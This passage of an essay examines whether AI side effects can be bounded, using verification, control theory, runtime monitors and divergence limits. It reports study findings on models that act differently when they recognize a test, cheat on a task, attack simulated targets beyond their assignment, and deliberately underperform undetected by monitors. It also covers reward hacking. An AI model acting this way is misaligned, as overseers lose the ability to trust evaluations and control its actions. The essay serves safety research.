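People who respond sensibly to a formula can violate the Lipschitz condition. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) proves this with applicants whose natural scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and for whom the effort of raising a score equals the difference between the squares of the new and old scores. For example, suppose passing is worth 1 unit of effort to each applicant. If the pass mark is exactly 1, nobody needs more than 1 unit to reach it, so everyone does. If the mark rises to 1.0001, applicants with natural scores below about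 0.014 would need more effort than passing is worth, so they stop trying and their scores drop from 1 to nearly 0.

| Rise in the pass mark | Share of applicants who give up | Average change in score, divided by the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14% | about 14 |
| 0.0001 | 1.4% | about 140 |
| 0.000001 | 0.14% | about 1,400 |

The ratio in the last column grows without limit as the rise gets smaller, so no finite $L$ exists. A developer who tested only a rise of 0.01 would measure a ratio of about 14 and have no reason to suspect that the ratio is unbounded.

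Researchers measuring real platforms have found large responses to small changes. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) asked how strongly a search engine can steer its users by rearranging results. This question was central to an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favoring its own shopping service.

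Over five months, more than 80 people made about 57,000 searches using a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their results before they saw them. When the extension swapped Google's first and second results, the original first result lost 42 percent of its clicks. When it swapped the first and third, the loss was more than 50 percent. When it combined a lower position with ads or shopping boxes, the loss reached 66 percent.

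Swapping two neighbors is the smallest possible change to the order of a list. A world model that recorded only which links appear on the page would represent both orders identically. The effect on clicks varies by setting. *Performative Power* (2022) used an earlier study of search advertising to calculate that moving an ad from the second slot to the first raises its clicks by 21 percent.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say their figures are lower bounds on the search engine's power, because they tried only a few modest rearrangements and Google could make others. This is the same limitation as with $L$. Still, the experiment is a good example of what a developer or regulator could do, because it used people's everyday searches and didn't need Google's cooperation.

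### Models that recognize a test

When someone tests an AI, a listener or search user usually has no reason to behave differently, but the AI may, and recent models are getting better at recognizing tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test designed to look like ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had GPT-6 Astra redo the final step while another model simulated the software tools' responses. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6 percent of these runs, compared with 2.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

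The simulation was fairly realistic. When a judge model had to pick the real record out of two, it chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. GPT-6 Astra's runs produced 34 flags for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement persisted when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had mentioned a possible test. That is decent evidence that GPT-6 Astra wasn't behaving better only because it suspected a test, although a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

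Models recognize that they are being tested much more often when the tests are more artificial. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7 percent of samples at the high setting. Apollo said that the low rates of misbehavior it found in GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because of this awareness and partly because Apollo had only three days. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's November system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

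Anthropic's measure also uses tools that read a model's internal state, so it doesn't rely on what the model writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post from November (cheema, 2026), quotes figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of that model's audit transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. The figure was 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. As cheema complains, the card gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

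One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. The post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempts the model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57 percent without it and 53 percent with it). The work took only a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task, so peralice calls the result very tentative.

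A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. The UK's AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks on a simulated network. The model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The model often reasoned about whether the environment was simulated. AISI notes that if it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence that it would attack real targets. However, in earlier incidents, other models wrongly decided that parts of a real environment were simulated and acted on that belief.

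This weakens the upper limit calculated from the 3,000 conversations. Suppose the AI recognizes 41 percent of them as tests and behaves perfectly in those. About 1,770 informative conversations remain, and the upper limit rises modestly, from 0.001 to about 0.0017. But this correction assumes that the AI is equally likely to recognize a test whether or not it is tempted to exploit the listener. If it recognizes a test whenever it meets a listener it would otherwise exploit, the 3,000 conversations give no information about what it would do to such a listener outside a test.

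Whether an AI is being tested is part of its environment, and this always changes between testing and deployment. The limit Bellot and colleagues proved on predicting an agent from its past behavior therefore applies to testing too. They note that the range of possible behavior is even wider if the agent is only approximately competent.

Some measurements avoid the problem because they don't depend on the AI's choices. Engineers can move a dam's gate by hand to find out how the river responds. A developer can instruct the AI to look for a bypass route instead of waiting to see whether it uses one unprompted. A route found this way is real whatever the AI believed about the test. A failed search is less reassuring because the AI may have deliberately underperformed. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this in evaluations when instructed to, without being caught by monitors built to detect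 it.

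## Can the premises be made true by design?

An AI may hide a bypass route from its developers by deliberately underperforming in a search for one, but it can't use a route that doesn't exist. Developers could therefore build the system so that everything the AI does must pass through an interface they control. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) compares this to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control fails.

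### Any action the AI could emit

An AI agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program, the agentic framework, which turns the model's output into actions, such as opening a file, and carries them out. Nobody can prove much about what a large model will do, but the framework is conventional software, so Moon and Varshney prove things about the framework alone. Their proof represents the AI as an empty procedure that may return any value of a type called Action, and the framework must follow a policy for every such value. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how developers trained the AI or how capable or deceptive it is.

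This approach was tried on PocketFlow, a minimal framework, with four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. If the agent tries to read a file outside the folder, the framework rejects the request.

The theorem relates a simple description of the framework to a detailed one. It assumes that the simple version obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions. It also assumes that each step of the detailed version matches a step of the simple one, with the same action and a corresponding effect, and that the detailed step obeys the policy if the simple one does. It concludes that every effect of the detailed version obeys the policy, whatever the AI does. The proof goes one step at a time, showing that the two versions start in matching states and that each step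 leaves them in matching states. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, confirmed all of this for PocketFlow and translated the verified code into Python.

### Effect exclusivity

To apply the theorem to a deployed agent, Moon and Varshney must also assume that every effect the agent can have on the outside world goes through the typed interface and appears in the model as an event. They call this assumption effect exclusivity. It is the premise of no bypass route applied to software, and the theorem doesn't prove it. Bugs in the Python runtime or the operating system could violate it, as could hardware faults or a network connection that somebody left open, as happened in Anthropic's misconfigured tests. Moon and Varshney leave these problems to other safeguards, chiefly a sandbox underneath the framework, and note that sandboxes are audited but not formally verified.

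Even so, the premise has become much easier to defend, because it is now a claim about a computer that engineers built and can inspect ("this program has no other way out") rather than a claim about the whole world ("the AI affects the world only through these variables").

The interface can also help with the premise of no hidden common cause by restricting what the AI observes. The AI that turns up the headphones when the listener steps off a curb has to know where the listener is. If no permitted action returns that information, the AI can't time the loud minutes that way. The designers would still have to notice indirect sources, such as a calendar in the workspace folder that shows when the listener walks to work.

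The proof is more useful when the interface is narrow. If one of the permitted actions is "run any command", the agent can do nearly everything through that action, and the policy can place few limits on it.

Persuasion and deception are out of scope even with a narrow interface, because the policy can refer to an action's type, its arguments and the state of the system, but not to what a text means to its reader. If the AI in the headphones has a "speak" action, the policy permits both the weather forecast and the persuasive speech. Recording every word wouldn't make a low-impact constraint work, because a complete record almost never matches the baseline. Containment verification avoids this problem by proving only that certain listed effects never happen. It doesn't limit the total effect of the permitted ones.

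Someone also has to write the policy, and Moon and Varshney found a way this can fail. They had Claude models write the specifications and proofs from a fixed template of variables. One of their two test agents had effects that the template didn't cover. When given that agent's code, the models identified the mismatch and left the closest variable blank. The safety rule about that variable was then trivially true, because nothing ever changed the variable. The specification still passed all three quality checks, and Dafny accepted the proof. Without the code, the models recorded the effect under that variable's name, so the rule was not trivially true.

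### Ten thousand verified lines

The layers beneath the framework can have proofs too. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the computer. In its best-verified configurations, the machine code behaves exactly as specified. One program can't alter another's data without permission, block its access to resources, or read its information.

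The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the kernel's 10,000 lines of verified code since the team completed the main proof in 2009. In that time, people have found defects in unverified configurations, such as the multicore one, and small ones in every kind of code that the proofs assume is correct. This is good evidence that such proofs work and that most of the remaining risk is in their assumptions.

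seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those assumptions. About 340 lines of low-level code (on Arm processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code have to be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory have to be absent or well behaved. The hardware has to work as the model predicts and stay within its operating conditions, which Thompson's evolved circuit didn't do on a cool evening. The proof of confidentiality also assumes that the hardware model contains every channel through which information can flow. About this one, the page says plainly, "We know this not to be the case." The proof is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model.

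The proof defines confidentiality by comparing two runs of the computer that start out identical except for a secret that one program holds. If the other program behaves the same way in both runs, no information about the secret has reached it. This is a case-by-case comparison like the one that repaired the switch, so a hidden common cause can't invalidate it.

Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) explain in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* why a faithful model isn't enough to establish this property. Suppose a specification requires a function to return an integer, but allows any integer. Code that returns a secret integer satisfies the specification but leaks the secret.

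A world model that allows a range of behaviors can fail in the same way. Suppose it allows a listener to give away anything from nothing to all their savings, with or without the AI. A verifier that compared only these two identical ranges would find no impact, even if the AI actually determined the amount. The seL4 proofs avoid this problem because their specification is exact wherever another program could observe the result, but nobody can write an exact specification of a listener.

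### Closing a channel that no model contained

Programs that share a processor also share parts such as memory caches, so they can pass information without permission by affecting how fast each other's code runs. The original seL4 proofs don't cover these timing channels, and the kernel's developers at first thought it wasn't feasible to prove there were none.

*Time Protection* (2018) proposed a way to close them. The operating system either gives each program its own portion of a shared part, or resets the part before the next program runs. Because the length of a reset can vary, and would itself carry information, the system always waits until the longest possible reset would have finished.

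The proposal turned out to need better hardware. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that the x86 and Arm chips in the early tests had no way to reset some of the shared parts, so the operating system couldn't close every channel. Researchers then added a reset instruction to an open-source processor. According to Buckley and colleagues, the instruction adds 0.4 percent more silicon and eliminates all known channels of this kind on that processor.

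Manufacturers don't say exactly how their chips order memory accesses, so Buckley and colleagues list every memory location that a program might touch and prove the result for all possible sequences of accesses to those locations. They show that time protection holds if the kernel and the hardware meet a set of stated requirements. Sison's group is still working this into seL4's main proofs. The result covers a single processor core and excludes physical channels such as heat, power draw and electromagnetic emissions, which are similar to the channels Thompson suspected his circuit used.

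Sison points out that running a verified framework on a verified kernel doesn't yet give one proof covering both, because nobody has fully proved that the kernel does what programmers expect from its manual. His group has nearly finished the proofs for a few important cases, so this gap looks closable. Getting this far took more than 15 years, a million lines of proof and a new processor instruction, for a system in which people designed every part.

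### Half a cent and a cent and a half

Isolation can close bypass routes, but it doesn't make the world respond smoothly to the effects that remain. Control engineers have a long-established way to deal with responses that their models leave out. They describe each component by its gain, the largest ratio of the size of its output to the size of its input:

$$\lVert G\rVert = \sup_{f,\,T}\frac{\lVert G f\rVert_T}{\lVert f\rVert_T}, \qquad \lVert f\rVert_T = \left(\int_0^T f(t)^2\,dt\right)^{1/2}.$$

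Here $f$ is any input signal, $Gf$ is the resulting output and $T$ is any length of time. Gain is much like a Lipschitz constant for whole histories.

Under the small-gain theorem, a loop of two components that feed into each other is stable if the product of their gains is less than one.

For example, an AI sets the price at a filling station, and its model leaves out a rival across the road. For every cent that the AI's price rises, the rival's rises by 1.5 cents. The AI sees more customers coming in and raises its own price by 0.5 cents for every cent the rival added. The product of the gains is $0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$. If something pushes the AI's price up by 1 cent, the rival adds 1.5 cents, the AI adds 0.75, the rival adds 1.125, the AI adds 0.5625, and so on. The AI's total increase is

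$$1 + 0.75 + 0.75^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.75} = 4 \text{ cents},$$

and the rival's is 6 cents. If the rival responded more strongly, the total would be larger:

| Gain of the rival | Product of the gains | AI's total increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 2 cents |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 4 cents |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 20 cents |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | no limit |

(A product above one isn't always disastrous, because responses in opposite directions can partly cancel. The theorem looks only at their size.)

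The theorem is useful because the designer needs to know very little about what the model omits. It could be one rival or ten, as long as their combined gain has a known upper limit. The designer controls the AI's gain, so if the rivals' gain might be as high as 4, keeping the AI's below 0.25 keeps the loop stable. Engineers do something similar when they make a controller respond weakly to fast changes, where models of physical systems are least accurate.

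But the designer still needs that upper limit, and measurements alone can't supply it. Physics and long experience can supply one for an electric motor, but nobody has a comparable limit on how strongly the rest of society might respond to an AI.

The theorem also rules out only runaway feedback. If the AI ignored the rival completely, its own gain would be zero and the loop would be stable, whatever the rival did. The rival's price would still change by 1.5 cents for every cent the AI changed its own, or by 1,000 cents if that were the rival's gain. A developer who worries about large effects on unmodeled variables therefore needs the rival's gain itself to be small.

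### Stable on paper

An adaptive controller changes its own settings as it runs, to suit a machine that its designers don't know exactly. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved several such controllers stable. But Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that these controllers could become unstable on realistic machines. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the machine's relative degree, which describes how its response falls off for very fast changes, and an upper limit on its complexity. Real machines always have some fast motions that the model leaves out, so the assumption fails in practice.

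The main example was a simulated machine with a slow response that takes about a second. The designers' model included this response but left out a second one, about 15 times faster and heavily damped. A steady signal passes through the fast part unchanged, so its effect is hard to notice in slow operation.

Rohrs and colleagues set the controller to hold the output constant and added a small, regular wave to the output. At one frequency, the oscillation grew until the system became unstable. At about half that frequency, the output seemed to settle, but one of the controller's settings kept drifting until the system became unstable.

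The drift comes from the rule for adjusting the settings. Each setting $k$ changes at a rate equal to the error $e$ multiplied by a measured signal $w$. If a disturbance puts a wave of the same frequency into both, so that $e = a\sin\omega t$ and $w = b + c\sin\omega t$, then

$$k(t) = k(0) + \int_0^t w\,e\,d\tau = k(0) + \frac{ac}{2}\,t + \text{terms that stay bounded}.$$

The middle term grows forever because the product of the two waves is never negative. With $a = c = 0.1$, the setting drifts by 0.005 per second, or 18 per hour. A bounded wave therefore produces an unbounded change, so the adjustment rule has infinite gain. The small-gain theorem then doesn't apply, because no response outside the model, however weak, brings the product of the gains below one.

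Shrinking the disturbance only delays instability. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that gets through, so making that disturbance ten times smaller makes the delay a hundred times longer. Anyone watching only the output during that time would have seen nothing alarming.

An earlier version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), concluded that engineers couldn't use these algorithms for practical adaptive control. The milder 1985 paper says that the algorithms are likely to become unstable if engineers use them exactly as published, and recommends considering them only with a stable backup controller or some other "safety net".

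The journal printed a reply by Karl Johan Åström, who had helped develop one of the criticized algorithms. He blamed the constant target given to the controller. Such a target provides enough information to determine one setting, but the controller was adjusting two, so the pair could drift along a line of equally good combinations. A target that varied slowly and strongly enough would determine both. Åström suggested adding such variation, or switching off the adaptation when the data are uninformative.

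The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes two lines of research that followed. One analyzed how much omitted behavior the original algorithms could tolerate, and the other modified the algorithms to tolerate more. Progress was slow. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) notes that a 1988 method achieved a finite gain in general, but the bound grew so quickly with uncertainty about the machine that the method guaranteed only negligible robustness. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) reports that most of the early remedies were qualitative or worked only locally. It proves that a simple modification, confining the settings to a fixed range, keeps the system bounded for any target signal, given a class of omitted dynamics that includes the one in Rohrs's example.

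*Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) lists the example among several failures that researchers had by then explained and found remedies for.

This history is fairly encouraging for machines and less so for a catch-all, because the remedies work for specified kinds or amounts of omitted behavior. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives a recent version of the condition. If $y$ and $u$ are the machine's recent outputs and inputs, the omitted effect at each step may be at most

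$$\delta\,(1 + \lVert y\rVert + \lVert u\rVert),$$

and $\delta$ has to stay below some threshold $\delta_0$. If the controller's model is a neural network, a larger network may fit the machine better, which reduces $\delta$. But it can also respond more sharply to its inputs, which reduces $\delta_0$. A more accurate model could therefore leave the controller less tolerant of the errors that remain. The paper leaves the size of this trade-off to future research.

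### Watching the water level

Developers can also check a model while the system is running. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives a monitor from a proof that a model is safe. The monitor is a small program that compares each new measurement with what the model allows. If a measurement doesn't fit, the proof no longer applies, and the system switches to a safe fallback action.

Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank holds 10 liters, and the controller sets the inflow at least once a second. At 9.4 liters, the inflow may be at most 0.6 liters per second, since a faster flow could fill the tank before the controller adjusts it again. If the controller issues a command for 0.9, the monitor rejects it before the valve moves. Now suppose the tank contains 6 liters and the inflow is 0.5. A second later, the model allows at most 6.5 liters. If the sensor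 reads 6.8, water is coming from a source the model doesn't include, and the fallback starts draining the tank.

So a monitor can detect something nobody thought of, as long as it disturbs a measured variable. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to machine code and tested it on commercially available robots. The main remaining assumption is that the physical model is faithful, and the monitors check this during operation.

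To guarantee that the fallback is safe, Mitsch and Platzer must also assume a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. For example, a pump that removes 1 liter per second is enough if an unknown pipe adds at most 0.3 liters per second, but no pump can guarantee safety if the pipe could add any amount.

A monitor also has to act early. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out that ordinary software can stop when it detects an error, but a car that detects a collision can't go back and try something else. The monitor therefore has to check the stopping distance. A wrong command is easier to deal with than a wrong model, because the monitor can discard a command before it takes effect but discovers an error in the model only from what has already happened. Similarly, a monitor can block an AI's message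 before it reaches a listener, but can't make the listener forget it.

For language-model agents, monitoring is less developed. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026). They found that monitoring during operation was the most mature way to enforce safety rules, but that its guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences. In one study, monitors blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions by agents that handled transactions. But in most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding rests on a single study.

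ModelPlex can handle some variables that no sensor measures. If the tank has no flow meter, the monitor can infer the inflow from the change in the water level, because the model connects the two. It can't do this for a variable that is missing from the model. For example, if the fallback drains the tank into a neighbor's cellar that the model leaves out, the water level still falls exactly as the model predicts, so the monitor doesn't detect the flooding.

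However good it is, a monitor that reads only the boundary variables can't detect a leak, because it receives identical data in all the situations that $\delta$ compares. It also has no measurements of the baseline. Monitoring can therefore test the model's predictions about the boundary variables while the AI is acting, but not the rest of the premise that the model is correct. Protecting the cellar would require a sensor there, and somebody would install one only if they had already thought of the cellar.

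## Does limiting the AI's outputs avoid the problem?

If the limit applied to the AI's own output, nobody would need a sensor in the cellar. A chatbot affects the world only through the text it produces, apart from physical side effects of computing such as heat, power use and radio emissions. If the complete text is the boundary variable, the developer needs only the probability that the AI gives to each possible text, not a model of listeners, elections or cellars. A language model calculates that probability anyway.

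A complete record of outputs was useless earlier because the baseline was an AI that does nothing, and a useful AI almost never matches that baseline. Several proposals instead use a trusted source of outputs as the baseline, such as a human expert or an older model with a good track record. The AI may then do what the trusted source might have done, but the constraint limits how much more likely the AI can be than the source to do it.

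### The best one percent

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an AI of this kind, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take in the same situation, weighted by likelihood. It ranks these actions by how well it predicts they will do the task, then picks at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 0.01$, this is roughly like collecting 100 human answers and using the best one.

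Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the base distribution and $P(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer drops the worse actions and scales up the rest by $1/q$, so $P(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$ for every action. Now let $c(a)$ be the average cost that action $a$ inflicts on the real world, which is never negative. Then

$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

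The guarantee holds even if nobody knows $c$ or has thought of the harm it measures. If the base distribution causes a catastrophe once in a million times, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ causes one at most once in ten thousand times. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes Taylor's results, no other strategy with the same guarantee does better at the task.

The bound holds however abruptly the world responds to an action, so it needs no continuity premise. It also holds when there is a hidden common cause, as long as the limit on $P(a)$ applies in every situation the AI can tell apart. For example, if the AI can at most double the probability of any choice, then saving its loud minutes for when the listener steps off a curb can at most double the chance of an accident at each curb.

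The condition that costs are never negative matters because the bound limits losses without counting the gains that offset them. Suppose 1 percent of ordinary actions lose a million dollars and another 1 percent gain a million, both in ways the AI's score ignores, so the base distribution breaks even. A quantilizer could pick only from the losing 1 percent and lose a million dollars every time. The bound still holds, since average losses have risen 100-fold from 10,000 dollars, but no gains offset them now. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that if the ignored part of an action's value can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, a quantilizer has no guarantee, while imitating the base distribution still has one.

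### Averages of ratios

Developers of language models commonly use a softer limit. They train a model to score well with a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. Because those predictions contain errors, they also penalize the model for drifting away from a reference model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

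where $P$ is the trained model and $Q$ the reference model. For each output, take the logarithm of how many times likelier training has made it, then average over the trained model's outputs. The unit is the nat.

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

With a limit of 0.02 nats, the total variation distance is at most 0.1. If the model affects the rest of the world only through its text, the data-processing inequality implies that no event's probability changes by more than 10 percentage points.

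That is little help with rare harms. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$, so a model can make a very rare output thousands of times more likely while barely increasing the divergence. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, so it penalizes large ratios much more. The table shows the highest probability each limit allows for a harm that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model.

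| Limit | Highest probability of the harm |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance of at most 0.1 | 10% |
| KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats | 0.29% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 0.02 | 0.014% |
| No output more than 100 times likelier | 0.01% |

The quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ (last row) gives the best protection against this harm, even though it behaves very differently from its base distribution overall. Its KL divergence from the base is 4.6 nats, 230 times the limit in the second row, and its total variation distance is 0.99.

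Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed how badly a KL limit can fail. They treat the reward as the sum of an answer's true quality and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if large errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential. For example, suppose that under the reference model, the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, in which case errors above $t$ average $2t$. A model can then raise its average reward by seeking out answers with huge errors very occasionally:

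| Errors the model seeks out | Chance under the reference model | Chance after training | Rise in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | about 20 | 0.08 nats |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | about 20 | 0.00015 nats |

Kwa and colleagues proved that, for every heavy-tailed reward distribution, a model can achieve a given gain in average reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence from the reference model. That gain consists entirely of error. The theorem applies to the average of any quantity, including damage. If damage under the reference model is heavy-tailed, a model with almost no KL divergence from it could do vastly more damage on average. By contrast, a quantilizer's average damage is at most $1/q$ times the reference model's, however heavy the tail.

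Loosening the KL penalty can raise average quality without limit if error and quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit. When Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts with extreme rewards, but a model that used the best one they found 1 percent of the time would diverge by about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points, too little to justify the divergence. However, they think that independence fails in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why this kind of training has worked so far.

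Later work has looked for better limits. The Rényi divergences range from KL divergence at one end to the logarithm of the largest probability ratio at the other. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting a Rényi divergence beyond the KL end prevents unbounded gains for a class of heavy tails, though not for tails as heavy as $1/t^2$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training toward solutions where the reward model is more accurate. This worked better than a KL penalty in its experiments, but it gives no bound on unmodeled harm.

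### Slightly less insulin

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues for comparing the states an AI reaches as well as the actions it takes. In one example, a simulated AI gives insulin to people with diabetes. The true goal is the patient's health, but the reward used in training prioritizes saving money on insulin. If the AI gives slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy would, its individual decisions look similar, but the patient's glucose can still end up far outside the healthy range.

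Their guarantee assumes that the training reward has a correlation $r$ with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. Let $\tilde G$ be the AI's gain over the base policy in training reward and $G$ its gain in true reward, both in standard deviations. Then

$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the states and actions that the two policies visit. With $r = 0.8$, $\tilde G = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the true gain is at least 0.5. If $\chi^2$ is 4 instead, the formula allows a loss of 0.25.

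In the insulin simulator, the base policy had a true score of about −73 (in thousands). An AI trained without any penalty scored −599. Penalizing the KL divergence between the AI's actions and the base policy's brought the score back to about −73, and penalizing the chi-squared divergence between the states and actions each policy visits raised it to −48. Both penalized scores use the penalty strength that gave the best true score, which a developer who can't measure the true reward wouldn't know. Comparing visited states also did better than comparing actions in simulations of traffic and a pandemic. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two comparisons are equivalent.

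The insulin result is a good argument against judging an AI one decision at a time. But the simulator has a complete list of states, which the real world lacks. A developer who compares visited states there has to decide which variables describe a state, so the comparison can again miss changes in unmodeled variables.

A limit on outputs can apply to the total divergence over the whole series of decisions. KL divergences add up, so an AI that diverges by 0.02 nats per decision has diverged by 2 nats after 100 decisions. Pinsker's inequality then gives a total variation distance of at most 1, which is true of any two distributions. Limits on probability ratios multiply, so if an AI picks from the best 1 percent three times in a row, a particular combination of three actions can become a million times as likely. A harm that requires that combination could go from a probability of one in a million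 to certain.

Harms that each arise from a single decision grow more slowly, but they still add up. A million conversations would produce one catastrophe on average if the base rate were one in a million, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could produce 100.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for keeping language models from reproducing copyrighted text, limits how far a whole text can depart from a safe model. The model gets a fixed allowance per token, measured by the logarithm of the largest ratio of its token probabilities to the safe model's. Unused allowance carries over, so the model might copy the safe model for most of a sentence and depart from it on one important word. The paper proves, by adding up the logarithms, that no complete text exceeds the total allowance. If the whole text may be at most 100 times more likely than under the safe model, the total allowance is 4.6 nats.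 Spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, that lets each token become only about 0.5 percent more likely.

### A teacher who says nothing

All these bounds are relative to the base distribution, so they are only as good as that distribution. Ideally, developers would use the behavior of trusted people, but they usually have only a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the difference between the two can undo the guarantee.

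An imitator in an unfamiliar situation can't be sure what the people it learned from would do, so it has to give some probability to actions they would never take. An AI that optimizes a reward can raise that probability. Cohen and colleagues proved that for an idealized imitator, once something unprecedented happens, there is a policy that gets nearly the highest possible reward and has only a small KL divergence from the imitator. The divergence is smaller when the goal, the event and the reward level can be described more briefly. More training data helps only by making the simplest unprecedented event more complicated, which happens extraordinarily slowly.

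Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model, playing both a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher to make the student's replies sound positive, with a fixed limit on KL divergence for the whole conversation. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher used much of its allowance early on to switch to silence. The student fell silent too, and continuing the pattern then added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. So the trained teacher was probably further from real people than from the model that imitates them.

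(Keeping the budget fixed and making the conversation longer didn't help, although it lowered the divergence per token. Silence became no less common, and with 20 nats it became more common.)

A quantilizer has the same weakness. If a person would never take some harmful action but the imitator takes it one time in a thousand, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may take it one time in ten.

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that considers many hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, an action that the people would never take gets a probability of zero. When they wrote, nobody had a practical way to build such an imitator, and they had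 not tested one in experiments.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) uses a similar idea with ordinary models. Suppose a developer has $k$ models and believes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm draws a text from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities that the models give the text}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}.$$

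If it has accepted nothing after $R$ tries, it gives no answer. Multiplying the chance of accepting a text by the chance of drawing it shows that each try produces that text with a probability no higher than its average probability under the safe models. With $R = 10$ and safe models that cause harm one time in a million, the risk is at most one in 100,000. A text that only one model would write is almost never accepted. But models trained on similar data can share a flaw, and then the developer may be wrong about how many are safe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), which builds on this method, assumes that safe models outnumber unsafe ones.

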